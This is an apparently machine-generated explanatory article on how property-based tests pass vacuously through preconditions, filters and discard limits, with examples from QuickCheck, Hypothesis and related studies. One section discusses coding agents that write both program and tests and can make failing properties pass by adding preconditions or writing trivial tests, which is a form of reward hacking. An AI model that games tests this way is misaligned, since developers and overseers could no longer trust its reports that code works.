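# Vacuous passes in property-based tests through preconditions, filters and discarded inputs

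## Property-based testing, preconditions and vacuous truth

In property-based testing, a programmer writes a general statement about a program, called a property, and a library tests it on many automatically generated inputs. The property should hold for every valid input. An ordinary unit test records one input and its expected output. Claessen and Hughes made the method popular with a library for the programming language Haskell, which they described in *QuickCheck* (2000). Similar libraries now exist for OCaml, Scala, Erlang, Rust and other languages. The one for Python is Hypothesis.

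Many properties hold only under a condition, such as a division rule that requires a nonzero divisor. If few of the generated inputs meet the condition, the library discards most of them, and the test can pass even though it has barely exercised the program. A test can also pass because the condition excludes exactly the inputs on which the program fails.

### The parts of a test

The following Hypothesis test checks Python's built-in function `divmod`, which divides one whole number by another and returns the quotient and the remainder.

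```python
from hypothesis import assume, given
from hypothesis.strategies import integers

@given(a=integers(), b=integers())
def test_division(a, b):
    assume(b != 0)
    q, r = divmod(a, b)
    assert q * b + r == a
```

The `@given` line sets up the generator, the code that produces random inputs, which Hypothesis calls a strategy. Here it draws two integers. The `assume` line is the precondition, the condition an input must meet before the property applies to it. The last line checks that quotient times divisor, plus remainder, equals the original number. Hypothesis runs the function on 100 inputs by default and reports a failure if the check fails or the program crashes.

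The first input that fails a test may be long and full of irrelevant detail, so the library looks for a smaller one that still fails and reports that instead. This is called shrinking. For example, the Hypothesis documentation has a deliberately false test which asserts that every integer from 0 to 200 is below 50. Whatever number first fails the test, Hypothesis reports 50, the smallest number that fails it.

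### The claim behind the test

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the claim behind a property-based test as

for all x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Here x is an input, f is the program, pre is the precondition and P is the check, which may use both the input and the output. The arrow means "implies". In the division test, x is the pair (a, b), pre(x) is "b is not zero", and P is the equation in the last line. According to *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (2026), this form covers the vast majority of uses of the method. It even fits fuzzing, where a tool feeds a program random data. In that case, the precondition accepts every input and the check is that the program did not crash.

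There are usually far too many possible inputs to test them all, so a property-based test tries only a sample. One failing valid input is enough to refute the property, but the property can still be false after a hundred valid inputs pass.

An implication with a false "if" part counts as true in logic, which strikes most people as odd the first time they meet it. Take the statement "if n is divisible by four, then n is even":

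| n | Divisible by four? | Even? | The implication | What a testing library does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | true | true | true | counts a passing case |
| no such number | true | false | false | reports a counterexample |
| 6 | false | true | true | throws the case away |
| 7 | false | false | true | throws the case away |

The convention is needed because of the words "for all". All numbers divisible by four are even, and 7 is not a counterexample because it isn't divisible by four. If the implication were false for 7, the general statement would be false too, so the implication counts as true for both 6 and 7.

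A general statement is true whenever nothing meets its condition. Logicians call this vacuous truth. For example, it is true that every prime number divisible by four is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. It is also true that none of them is a perfect square, so we learn nothing about squares from either statement. Python's `all` function, which checks whether every item in a list is true, follows the same convention and returns true for an empty list.

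A library that followed the truth table literally would count 6 and 7 as successes. Claessen and Hughes avoided this in QuickCheck by giving properties with preconditions their own type instead of a plain true or false result, and the library tries to find 100 cases that meet the condition. This corrects the count, but the cases that remain may still be poor tests. Their quality depends on which inputs are sampled, whereas vacuous truth in logic concerns the whole input space. A property can apply to billions of inputs even if a given run generates none of them.

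### Why preconditions exist

Tests sometimes have good reason to discard inputs. Without the `assume` line, the division test would eventually try b = 0, and Python would raise an error. The test would then fail even though the error is correct behaviour, since division by zero has no answer. Naziri and colleagues call a failure on an invalid input a false alarm.

Data structures give less trivial cases. A binary search tree stores keys so that everything to the left of a key is smaller and everything to the right is larger. *Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the property that inserting a key into a valid search tree gives a valid search tree. The property has to begin with "if the tree is valid" because insertion relies on the existing order, so even correct code will return an invalid tree when given one.

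Preconditions also differ enormously in how much they reject. Keles and colleagues report that generating arbitrary trees and filtering out the invalid ones works well for search trees, where it finds every bug in a standard guide to writing properties. It works less well for red-black trees, which must also satisfy rules about balance. They call the approach hopeless for C programs free of undefined behaviour (operations to which the language gives no meaning), because random text is practically never such a program. A compiler tester still needs that precondition, so the generator must build valid programs directly instead of relying on a filter to find them.

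A precondition is still a judgement by whoever wrote the test. In the last row of the table above, the library discards an input on which the check would have failed. This avoids a false alarm if the precondition is right, but hides a bug if it is too narrow.

### Discards and vacuous passes

A discard is a generated test case that the library throws away because its input failed a precondition or filter. It counts as neither a pass nor a failure. A valid test case is one whose input met every precondition, so the check itself ran. The acceptance rate, p, is the share of generated test cases that are valid. To get 100 valid cases, a library has to generate about 200 cases when p = 0.5 and about 100,000 when p = 0.001.

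A vacuous pass is a passing result in which the check ran on no inputs, or on none that could have made it fail. An input could have made the check fail if it would have exposed a fault the program might have had. Possible faults count because no valid input makes a sound check fail on a correct program, and counting only actual faults would make every test of a correct program vacuous. Testers represent possible faults with mutants, which are copies of a program with a small deliberate fault.

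In the first case, the generator produces no valid inputs. Mo, Ulfat and colleagues (2026), in *PROGRESS*, give an example from a property that the language model Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for a Java library. The property is that converting a cookie to text and back preserves its name, so its precondition requires an input with a field called "name". But the generator produced objects with a single field whose name was a random string of up to eight letters. The Java testing library jqwik discarded all 1,000 inputs it tried, so the check never ran. The property was correct, and a generator that always included a "name" field would have met the precondition.

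Mo and colleagues ran 150 such properties under plain jqwik for three minutes each, and only 18 of them received any input that satisfied all the preconditions. They had picked properties for which jqwik needed more than ten attempts to get past the first precondition, so the result shows how severe the problem can be when preconditions are hard to satisfy, but not how common such preconditions are.

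A run with no valid inputs does not always end in a pass. Many libraries have a discard limit, a number or ratio of discards at which they stop and report that they could not test the property. The limit applies only to discards that the library can count. Hypothesis' *Adapting strategies* warns that if the test function returns early when b is zero, the case counts as a pass although no assertion ran.

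A pass on very few valid inputs is weak evidence. Suppose a fault affects one valid input in a hundred, and the test draws valid inputs independently. A hundred valid inputs will expose the fault with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, while three will expose it with probability of about 3%. Such a pass is vacuous only if none of the inputs could have revealed a fault, though in practice the difference between a weak pass and a vacuous one may not matter much.

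A vacuous pass is hardest to notice when a run has plenty of valid inputs but none that could make the test fail. For example, a sorting function might wrongly drop repeated numbers, so that the list 3, 1, 3 comes back as 1, 3. A test that compares its output with that of a trusted sorting function can catch this bug. But if a precondition requires that the list contain no repeats, it excludes exactly the inputs on which the function is wrong. Many random lists still satisfy the precondition, so the test soon has its 100 valid cases, and all of them pass. Too few inputs are discarded to trigger a discard limit.

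Less extreme versions happen by accident. Claessen and Hughes tested insertion into a sorted list, with the precondition that the list was already sorted, and QuickCheck reported 100 passed tests. They then had it print the list lengths, which showed that 49 lists were empty and 32 had one element. They point out that it is easy to write a faulty insertion function that works on lists of at most one element. Only the other 19 tests could have exposed such a fault, so "passed 100 tests" overstates how thoroughly the function was tested.

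A test can miss bugs even when its acceptance rate is 100%. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026), in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing*, describe a generator of natural numbers that stops at 0 half the time and otherwise adds one and tries again. It can produce any natural number, but the chance of getting one above 30 is less than one in two billion. A test using it is therefore very unlikely to find a fault that appears only with such numbers, even though no precondition discards any inputs.

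A weak check can also produce an empty pass. Naziri and colleagues mention a test that checks only that a sorting function's output is in order. A function that loses elements but returns the rest in order passes this test on every input, so fixing the problem requires a stronger check rather than better inputs.

### When one agent writes the program and the test

Programmers who write a property usually want to find out whether their code is wrong. A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands, may instead be working to make the tests pass. It writes the program and the tests, repairs whatever fails and stops when everything passes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) argues that a passing test suite is then no longer independent evidence. The tests act as a reward, and far more programs will pass a finite set of tests than will meet the specification.

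This can go wrong even when no one is gaming anything. An agent that misreads the specification can repeat the mistake in both the program and the tests, so that the two agree. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) discusses how errors carry over from code to tests in this way. Even an agent that understands the task tests only what it thought of. In Sion and April's own experiment, the agents wrote correct programs, but their tests caught fewer of 46 planted faults than tests written by a verifier without the builder's context.

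Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves the term for exploits of a reward or measurement mechanism. It treats reward hacking as closely related to specification gaming, the broader behavior of satisfying an objective literally while missing its purpose.

Adding a precondition is a very easy way to make a failing property pass. When Hypothesis reports that the sorting function fails on a list with repeats, the agent can make the test pass by repairing the function or by adding one line that discards lists with repeats. The added line looks just like the one that guards against a zero divisor, and the agent may add it in good faith. Naziri and colleagues describe Agentic-PBT, a tool that instructs a coding agent to revise its test whenever it judges a failure to be a false alarm. A careful human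 tester would also do this. But the edit is the same whether the judgement is right or wrong, and an agent rewarded for a pass has a reason to call failures false alarms.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that a single model rewarded for both code and tests can collect easy rewards by writing trivial tests if it can see the code. To avoid this, they trained two models, one rewarded when its code passes and the other mainly for valid tests that expose defects. They did not measure how often a single model would cheat, but they found that a test-writing model rewarded only for the validity of its tests drifted towards trivial ones. Those tests had a fixed input and an expected answer, so the finding applies to preconditions only by analogy.

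## How inputs are discarded and which inputs remain

QuickCheck and Hypothesis both discard inputs that fail a precondition, but at different points in a run. The timing affects how much work a discard wastes and how many discards the library reports. Programmers can also restrict a test in ways that produce no discards. When a library discards inputs, those that remain tend to be shorter and simpler than the full set the generator produced.

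### Preconditions in QuickCheck and Hypothesis

In QuickCheck, the precondition stands to the left of an arrow, `==>`, and the check stands to its right. Claessen and Hughes give the example that the larger of two numbers x and y is y whenever x is at most y:

```haskell
prop_MaxLe x y = x <= y ==> max x y == y
```

Suppose the generator produces x = 5 and y = 2, so that `x <= y` is false. Two lines in the source code of QuickCheck define what happens next:

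```haskell
False ==> _ = property Discard
True  ==> p = property p
```

The underscore stands for the check, which QuickCheck ignores here, so `max` never runs on this pair. Every test case has a result field that holds true for a pass, false for a failure and "Nothing" for a discard. This pair gets "Nothing", so QuickCheck adds one to its discard count. It keeps generating pairs until 100 have met the precondition or it reaches its discard limit.

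A slow program can also cause discards. QuickCheck's function `discardAfter` discards any test case that takes longer than a set time, which helps with algorithms that are extremely slow on a few inputs. But it also discards inputs on which a faulty program loops forever. A similar function, `within`, reports a failure in that case.

In Hypothesis, a precondition can appear anywhere in a test, because `assume()` is an ordinary function call. If Hypothesis draws a = 7 and b = 0 for the division test from the previous section, the first line, `assume(b != 0)`, raises an `UnsatisfiedAssumption` exception, which ends the function before it reaches `divmod`. Hypothesis catches the exception, marks the test case as invalid, and draws a new a and b. Invalid cases do not count towards the 100 examples, so a test that assumes a random integer is even runs about 200 times.

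`assume()` can appear on any line of a test, even after the program has run. In the division test, placing `assume(q * b + r == a)` after the call to `divmod` would discard every case that would fail the final check. The same can happen in QuickCheck if the condition to the left of the arrow calls the program. A precondition is supposed to depend only on the input, but neither library enforces this.

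### Filters and the three tries

A filter applies to one generator instead of the whole test. For example, `integers().filter(lambda n: n != 0)` generates nonzero integers. The basic method is rejection sampling, which means drawing values until one meets the condition. This could take forever if the condition is very hard or impossible to meet, so Hypothesis stops after three draws and discards the test case:

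```python
for attempt in range(3):
    value = draw(strategy)
    if condition(value):
        return value
assume(False)
```

The blog post *Rejection Sampling in Hypothesis* explains that searching longer seems largely not worth it, since the next test case offers another chance, and that the number three is fairly arbitrary.

Let q be the probability that a single draw meets the condition. If the draws are independent, all three miss with probability (1 − q)³. The filter therefore lets a test case through with probability

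p = 1 − (1 − q)³

With `assume()`, a test case gets one draw and p is simply q.

| Chance that one draw meets the condition | Acceptance rate with `assume()` | Acceptance rate with `.filter()` |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 2.97% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.30% |

Multiplying out the formula gives 3q − 3q² + q³, which is close to 3q when q is small. A filter can therefore raise the acceptance rate at most threefold, so a test whose condition holds once in a million draws will still discard almost all its inputs.

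The filter does not reduce the number of draws per valid case either. Hypothesis always makes a first draw, makes a second with probability 1 − q and a third with probability (1 − q)². The average is 3 − 3q + q² draws per test case, and dividing by the proportion of test cases that pass the filter gives 1/q draws per valid case, exactly as with `assume()`. The filter saves work on the rest of the test case, which Hypothesis keeps while it redraws the one value. Because of these retries, the count of discarded test cases understates how often the condition rejects a value. A filter for even integers rejects half of all draws but should discard only one test case in eight.

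Hypothesis' sample output only roughly fits the formula, which gives about 14 invalid cases per 100 valid ones for a test with the even-integer filter. An older manual, *Details and advanced features*, shows a run with 12, and the current *API Reference* shows one with 32. In the second run, about 72 test cases failed the filter on the first draw, and 32 of them (44%) failed it twice more, compared with the 25% expected from independent draws. The draws within a test case were probably not independent, so the formula gives only an estimate.

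Some filters produce no discards at all. Hypothesis can often rewrite a simple condition into the generator, so that it draws only suitable values in the first place. Conditions on the length of a list are one case. It also has a special method for `sampled_from`, which picks from a given list of values. After three misses, Hypothesis goes through the list, finds the values that meet the condition and picks one of those. Consider this generator:

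```python
sampled_from(range(1000)).filter(lambda n: n == 7)
```

Hypothesis discards none of the test cases, and all of them have n = 7, although the formula gives a discard rate of 99.7%. A very strict condition can therefore produce few discards.

Other libraries also distinguish redrawing one value from redrawing everything. Rust's Proptest library has "local" filters, which redraw a single value, and "global" ones, written with `prop_assume!`, which reject the whole test case. It limits the two kinds of rejection separately because global rejections take much more work than local ones.

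Filters also affect shrinking. When a filter rejects a smaller input, Proptest has no test result, so it treats the rejection as a pass and moves back toward larger inputs. It can therefore miss an even smaller failing input that the filter would have accepted. Hypothesis shrinks the sequence of random choices behind an input, including those made for rejected draws. It marks the choices from rejected draws as discarded and tries to delete them all at once. If this works, the shorter sequence looks as though every filter had accepted its first draw.

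### Restrictions that no library counts

A programmer can exclude the same inputs without `assume()` or a filter. Take the faulty sorting function from the previous section, which drops repeated numbers, and call it `my_sort`. The test compares its result with that of Python's own `sorted`. Let `distinct(xs)` be true if the list `xs` has no repeats. The list 3, 1, 3 exposes the fault unless the test restricts its inputs in one of these ways:

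| Restriction | Code | What Hypothesis records for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | `assume(distinct(xs))` | a discard |
| "If" around the assertion | `if distinct(xs): assert my_sort(xs) == sorted(xs)` | a pass |
| "Not p or q" inside the assertion | `assert not distinct(xs) or my_sort(xs) == sorted(xs)` | a pass |
| Early return | `if not distinct(xs): return` | a pass |
| Caught exception | `with suppress(Exception): assert my_sort(xs) == sorted(xs)` | a pass |
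| Narrowed generator | `@given(permutations([1, 2, 3]))` | nothing, because the list never comes up |

Only the first row adds to the discards. The others all lead to an ordinary passing result with no invalid examples.

Hypothesis treats an early return the same as a completed check, because in both cases the test function ends without an exception. Suppose a condition holds for one input in a hundred. With `assume()`, Hypothesis would need about 10,000 test cases to find 100 valid ones, and it may stop long before that. With an early return, it stops after 100 test cases and reports a pass. On average, only one of those cases reaches the assertion, and the chance that none do is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰).

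"Not p or q" is another way to write the logical implication from the previous section. QuickCheck discards unsorted lists when it tests `ordered xs ==> ordered (insert x xs)`. But `not (ordered xs) || ordered (insert x xs)` is an ordinary Boolean expression that is true for every unsorted list, so QuickCheck counts each one towards its 100 passed tests.

Catching exceptions hides the most failures. A failed assertion in Python is an exception, so `suppress(Exception)` hides wrong answers as well as crashes, and the test in the table can never fail that way on any list. Catching exceptions can also turn counted discards into passes. `assume()` raises an ordinary Python exception, so a test that wraps its whole body in `try` and `except Exception` will catch it before Hypothesis does. The function then ends normally, and Hypothesis records a pass.

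The number of test cases may reveal that a generator has been narrowed. For example, `integers(0, 19)` can produce only 20 values, so Hypothesis stops after trying each one once instead of running 100 examples. This works only for very small sets. With a generator of 200 harmless lists, Hypothesis would still run all 100 examples.

Each of these constructions has legitimate uses. An "if" is harmless when the other branch has its own assertion, for example that division by zero raises an error. A generator that produces only valid inputs is often better than a precondition. So a reader has to work out which inputs a line excludes and whether the program should handle them.

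Recent versions of QuickCheck also make counted discards more visible than Hypothesis does. They print the number beside the result, as in "passed 100 tests; 135 discarded". Hypothesis lists its invalid examples in a statistics report, which pytest users have to request with an extra option.

### Inputs listed with @example

Programmers often want a test to include particular inputs, such as one that caused a bug. In Hypothesis they can list these with `@example`, and Hypothesis tries them before it generates random inputs. But `assume()` applies to these inputs too, so if one fails the condition, Hypothesis skips it without a warning and the test can still pass.

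A user complained about this on the project's mailing list (Wolneykien, 2022, *Should assume() filter explicit examples?*). He considered it an error because the code looks as if all the listed examples pass when some have not been checked. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, one of the developers, replied that the behaviour was a little odd but deliberate.

The reason has to do with tests that combine several sources of inputs. Before version 5.11.0, a listed input that failed an assumption made the whole test fail. The Hypothesis (2020) release notes for that version give a test like this one:

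```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("threshold", [0.5, 1])
@given(x=floats(0, 1))
@example(x=0.56789)
def test_below(x, threshold):
    assume(x < threshold)
    ...
```

Here pytest runs the test once with a threshold of 0.5 and once with a threshold of 1. The listed value, 0.56789, is valid only in the second run. Under the old rule, the first run failed even though nothing was wrong with the program. According to a comment in the Hypothesis source code, skipping such inputs is also useful while a programmer is developing a test, and for replaying a saved failure when pytest supplies the other arguments.

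Hatfield-Dodds looked for a way to warn the user when `assume()` skipped every listed example, but found none that avoided false alarms, because programmers often run a test with only some of its parameter values. In the test above, someone who ran only the threshold of 0.5 would get the warning even though the example works in the full run.

An input listed with `@example` can be discarded without being checked. Suppose a programmer adds the list 3, 1, 3 as an `@example` after finding a sorting bug. If someone later adds `assume(distinct(xs))`, Hypothesis discards the list because 3 appears twice, and never checks the property for it. The example stays in the file and still appears to protect against the bug.

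### Why short inputs survive

Discarding changes the mix of inputs. To see by how much, divide the generated inputs into groups, for instance by length. Let s be a group's share of all generated inputs and a the acceptance rate within that group. If p is the overall acceptance rate, the group's share of the valid inputs is

s × a / p

Discarding invalid inputs reduces a group's share of the inputs if its acceptance rate is below average and increases it if the rate is above average. The relative frequency of any two valid inputs stays the same. If the generator produces the empty list ten times as often as `[1, 2]`, the empty list is still ten times as common after the discards. Long lists become rare because most of those generated are invalid, and the library does not replace them with valid lists of the same length.

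Sorted lists are the standard example. A list of n different numbers can come in n! orders (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n), and only one is ascending. If all orders are equally likely, the list is sorted with probability 1/n!. A list with no elements or one element is always sorted, but the probability falls to 1 in 2 for two elements, 1 in 120 for five, and 1 in 3,628,800 for ten.

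QuickCheck has two functions for inspecting the inputs that survive. `classify` labels the test cases that meet some condition and prints their percentage, and `collect` prints how often each value of some quantity occurs. Neither changes what the property requires. Claessen and Hughes used `classify` to label empty lists as "trivial" in their test of insertion into a sorted list:

```haskell
prop_Insert x xs =
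  ordered xs ==>
  classify (null xs) "trivial" $
  ordered (insert x xs)
```

QuickCheck reported that 43% of the 100 passing tests were trivial. Replacing the `classify` line with `collect (length xs)` gave the list lengths mentioned in the previous section.

The formula's predictions are close to these lengths. The same paper defines a list generator that adds another element with probability 4/5 each time, which gives an average length of four. The table below assumes that this generator produced the lists and that the numbers in each list are all different.

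| List length | Share of generated lists | Chance of being sorted | Predicted share of valid lists | Share that QuickCheck printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1 | 45% | 49% |
| 1 | 16% | 1 | 36% | 32% |
| 2 | 13% | 1/2 | 14% | 12% |
| 3 | 10% | 1/6 | 4% | 4% |
| 4 | 8% | 1/24 | 0.8% | 2% |
| 5 | 7% | 1/120 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 6 or more | 26% | 1/720 or less | under 0.1% | 0% |

The average list length falls from 4 among generated inputs to 0.8 among those the test uses. Lists of six or more elements make up a quarter of the generated inputs but almost none of those used. Yet the overall acceptance rate is about 45%, which doesn't suggest a problem.

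Claessen and Hughes thought the 19 lists with more than one element were fairly strong evidence for the property, but they worried that short lists dominated so strongly. How much evidence the 19 tests provide depends on the fault. They are plenty if insertion goes wrong on every list of two or more elements, but only one of them could have caught a fault that appears only on lists of five or more. Running more tests is a slow way to get longer lists, since by the same calculation only about one valid list in 700 has five or more elements. Claessen and Hughes preferred to use a generator that builds sorted lists directly.

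The skew toward short lists does not depend much on the generator. If a generator picks every length up to some large maximum equally often, the sorted lists have an average length of almost exactly 1, and 26% of them have at least two elements. The QuickCheck documentation has a sample run in which 26% of the sorted lists had more than one element. In another, QuickCheck discarded 1,684 lists to get 100 sorted ones, which had 109 elements in total.

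The documentation also gives the example of a chatroom where a user can log in, log out or send a message. The test generates random sequences of these commands, and its precondition rejects invalid sequences, such as those that send a message before logging in. QuickCheck discarded 2,775 sequences and reported 100 passed tests. Of the 100 valid sequences, 60 contained no commands and 20 contained only one. Together, the tests sent about 15 messages. Logging in, logging out and logging in again takes at least three commands, and only five sequences were that long, so the run would probably have missed a fault in the second login.

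Discarding can distort other properties of the inputs besides length. A Hypothesis tutorial tests exact division with the precondition `assume(a % b == 0)`, which requires b to divide a. A random large number is divisible by b with probability about 1/b, so small divisors meet the precondition far more often than large ones. Suppose b is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000. Divisors up to 10 then make up 1% of the generated cases but 39% of the valid ones, and the test divides by 1 in 13% of the valid cases.

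Where a test applies a condition also affects how many inputs remain. Suppose a test needs lists of even numbers, and half of all integers drawn are even. If the test generates a list of ten integers and then assumes that they are all even, the list is kept with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If the test instead filters each element as it is generated, with up to three tries per element, the list is kept with probability (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%. Filtering each element skews the remaining inputs towards short lists much less, but some skew remains because each extra element is another chance for the filter to run out of tries.

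### Discards in a test of secure machines

In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2015), Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues measured how much the choice of generator matters when a property has a demanding precondition. They used QuickCheck to test designs for a simple computer that labels every number as public or secret. The property, noninterference, is that secret numbers must not influence public results. A test case is two copies of a program that differ only in their secret numbers. If both copies reach a Halt instruction, the memory that an outsider can observe must then be the same in both.

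Two random programs would almost never match in everything except their secrets, so the team generated one program and varied its secret numbers to get the other. This satisfied the precondition's requirement that the two match. The precondition also required both programs to halt properly, so QuickCheck discarded every pair in which either one crashed.

Hriţcu and colleagues warned that a high proportion of discards can make testing ineffective or badly skew the test cases, since some kinds of test case are more likely to be discarded than others. To measure the effect, they planted six bugs in the machine, one at a time, and recorded QuickCheck's average time to find each. One bug labeled the sum of a public and a secret number "public". Each test ran for five minutes or until it had found 4,000 counterexamples.

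They compared five ways of generating programs. The naive method chose each instruction at random, with all seven types equally likely. The weighted method chose Push, which puts a number on the machine's stack, and Halt more often. The third method also generated short sequences that make sense together, such as two Push instructions followed by a Store, which writes a number to memory. The fourth added a preference for numbers that are valid memory addresses. The last, generation by execution, ran the program while building it and added only instructions that would not crash the machine in its current state.

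| Method | Discarded | Average steps per program | Tests per second | Bugs found, out of 6 | Average time to find the addition bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 79% | 0.47 | 24,129 | 4 | 83 seconds |
| Weighted | 62% | 2.69 | 11,466 | 4 | 5.3 seconds |
| Sequences | 65% | 3.86 | 8,541 | 6 | 0.56 seconds |
| Sequences and valid addresses | 59% | 4.22 | 7,915 | 6 | 0.03 seconds |
| Generation by execution | 4% | 11.60 | 3,284 | 6 | 0.0009 seconds |

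With the naive method, 74% of programs crashed because an instruction tried to take a number from an empty stack. The stack starts out empty and four of the seven instruction types need something on it, so most programs failed at once. Only 21% reached a Halt. One program in seven (14%) starts with Halt, so about two thirds of the programs that met the precondition stopped before doing anything. Such a program can't reveal a leak, because a counterexample needs at least a Store, a Halt and the instructions that produce the bad value. The shortest one the team shows has four instructions.

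The naive method ran more valid tests per second than generation by execution, about 5,000 compared with about 3,200, even if its total of 24,129 tests per second includes the discards. It still took roughly 96,000 times as long to find the addition bug, because so few of its valid programs did anything that could expose it.

The discard rate alone is also a poor guide to a generator's quality. Moving from the weighted method to sequences raised the rate slightly, from 62% to 65%. But the sequences exposed the addition bug almost ten times as fast and found two bugs that the weighted method had missed, so the programs that survived were more useful. Generation by execution had the fewest discards, but it was not the best method for every bug. It took about twice as long as sequences with valid addresses to find one of the faults in the Store instruction, though both needed less than a thousandth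 of a second.

The team then added jumps and procedure calls to the machine, and the discard rate for generation by execution rose to 65% because it was harder to predict whether an instruction would cause a crash later. Programs could also loop, and the test discarded any that ran for more than 50 steps without halting. In 18% of the pairs, both copies looped. The method now failed to find one of the bugs within the five-minute limit. When the researchers made the check stricter by comparing the stack as well as the memory, QuickCheck found that bug in 52 seconds on average, and the discard rate was still 65%.

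## Discard limits in QuickCheck and similar libraries

How well a discard limit protects against vacuous passes depends on how many discards it allows and whether the test runner treats reaching the limit as a failure.

### QuickCheck's loop

Before each test case, QuickCheck checks whether it has enough valid cases. If so, it reports a pass. If not, it checks whether it has made too many discards, and if it hasn't, it generates another input. The target is 100 valid cases by default. The limit depends on a setting called `maxDiscardRatio`, which is 10 by default. In the source code of QuickCheck, the condition for giving up amounts to

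⌊d / r⌋ ≥ max(n, N)

Here d is the number of discards so far, r is `maxDiscardRatio`, n is the number of valid cases so far and N is the target. The half-brackets mean rounding down. In an ordinary run n stays below N until the test passes, so the right-hand side is 100 and QuickCheck gives up at the 1,000th discard. (The maximum matters only when `checkCoverage`, which checks the mix of inputs, extends a run past its target.)

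The documentation describes the ratio as the maximum number of discarded tests per successful test, but the code compares the discards with the target number of successes, not the successes so far. So a run with 999 discards and no valid cases will continue. With a ratio of 0, QuickCheck gives up at the first discard.

Take the property that if x is 13, then x is odd:

```haskell
x == 13 ==> mod x 2 == 1
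```

A mailing-list message by Rogan (2015) includes a run of this property that ended with "Gave up! Passed only 6 tests."

All six tests used the input 13, the only number that meets the condition, so one test was enough to settle whether the property is true. Giving up is therefore not the same as a vacuous pass. Raising the limit until QuickCheck reached 100 valid cases would only add 94 more tests of 13.

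The rule has been fairly stable. According to the QuickCheck changelog (2026), in 2012 version 2.5 replaced a fixed maximum number of discards with the ratio. The entry for version 2.18, released in February 2026, lists no change to the rule.

### The acceptance rate that a limit implies

Suppose each generated input is valid with probability p, independently of the others. A run needs N/p inputs on average to get N valid ones, and it discards N(1 − p)/p of them. Setting this equal to the limit D and solving for p gives

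p = N / (N + D)

If a library requires N valid cases and allows D discards, a run is about as likely to finish as to give up when the acceptance rate is N/(N + D). With 100 valid cases and 1,000 discards, this threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of D to N, so a library that allows r discards per required case has a threshold of 1/(1 + r).

The change from giving up to finishing is quite sharp. A QuickCheck run finishes if at least 100 of its first 1,099 inputs are valid, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of that:

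| Acceptance rate | Chance that the run finishes |
|---|---|
| 7% | 0.5% |
| 8% | 10% |
| 9% | 47% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 12% | 99.9% |

A pass under the default settings therefore guarantees only that at least 9.1% of the generated inputs were valid (100 out of 1,099). Claessen and Hughes's test of insertion into a sorted list accepted about 45% of its inputs, by the calculation in the previous section. It would discard only about 120 inputs before reaching 100 valid ones, far below the limit, even though four fifths of its valid lists had at most one element.

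### Why discards make the inputs larger

The formula treats the acceptance rate as constant, but in QuickCheck it usually changes during a run. QuickCheck passes every generator a number called the size, which controls how large the inputs can be. At size s, for example, a random integer lies between −s and s. The size starts at 0 and goes up by one with each valid case, so a run tries small inputs first.

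If only valid cases increased the input size, QuickCheck could get stuck when a precondition rules out small inputs. Smallbone (2012), in *maxSize argument*, gives the example of a property about nonempty lists. At size 0 every list is empty, so QuickCheck would discard every case, stay at size 0 and never generate a nonempty list. QuickCheck therefore also increases the size by one for every ten discards.

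Smallbone, who maintains the library, was answering a user who had found a bug in this rule. The user had set the maximum size to 4 and tested the property that if x is at least 0, then x is at most 4. It should have held for every integer QuickCheck could generate, but it failed on 5 after 52 tests because discarding negative numbers had pushed the size past its maximum. QuickCheck also never reduced the size again, so 500 discards raised it by 50 for the rest of the run. Smallbone's fix capped the size and made it fall back after the next valid case.

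With the default settings, the current rule is

size = min(100, n + ⌊d′ / 10⌋)

where n is again the number of valid cases so far and d′ counts only the discards since the last one. If a run allows fewer than 30 discards in total, QuickCheck raises the size faster. A comment in the source code explains that it might otherwise stop too early.

For the property about 13, QuickCheck can't generate a 13 until the size reaches 13, which takes 130 discards. If all the integers in the range are equally likely, each draw then has a 1 in 27 chance of being 13, and the chance shrinks as the range widens. The first 13 takes about 160 discards on average. The size then drops back to 1 and starts growing again. It restarts slightly higher after each valid case, so each of the next few takes about ten fewer discards than the one before. By this reckoning, the 1,000 discards run out after about seven valid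 cases, close to the six in Rogan's example. With the condition x == 1000, QuickCheck would give up without finding any valid cases, because the size never goes above 100.

Larger inputs lead to more discards when they rarely meet the precondition. Suppose a property requires a sorted list, and that a list at size s is equally likely to have any length from 0 to s, with distinct numbers in random order. The chance that the list is sorted is 1 at length 0, 1 at length 1, 1/2 at length 2, 1/6 at length 3 and so on, and these chances add up to nearly e, or 2.718. The overall probability that the list is sorted is therefore about e/(s + 1), which is 27% at size 9 and 2.7% at size 99. Each valid case raises the size, so sorted lists become rarer during the run.

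At these rates, generating 100 sorted lists should take roughly 1,800 discards. The sample run in the QuickCheck documentation, described in the previous section, took 1,684. Neither that run nor the chatroom example, which had 2,775 discards, could have finished under the current default limit. The sorted-list test would give up after about 75 valid cases.

Those 75 lists would be nearly as good a test as the full 100, since both sets consist mostly of lists with at most one element. The extra 25 would come from the largest sizes, but most of them would be just as short.

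### Limits in other libraries

Other libraries also limit discards, but their limits differ widely. Hedgehog, another Haskell library, also runs 100 tests by default but allows only 100 discards. ScalaTest, a test runner for Scala that can run ScalaCheck properties, sets the limit as a multiple of the number of successful tests. Its documentation gives the example of a multiple of 4, which allows 400 discards in a run of 100 tests. The JavaScript library fast-check calls discards "skips". According to fast-check's *Interface*, a test fails if its skips exceed the number of runs, 100 by default, multiplied by a setting called `maxSkipsPerRun`.

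| Library | Discard limit | Acceptance rate for an even chance of finishing | Result at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickCheck | 1,000 for 100 valid cases | 9% | "Gave up!", which QuickCheck does not class as a success |
| Hedgehog | 100 for 100 valid cases | 50% | the runner gives up |
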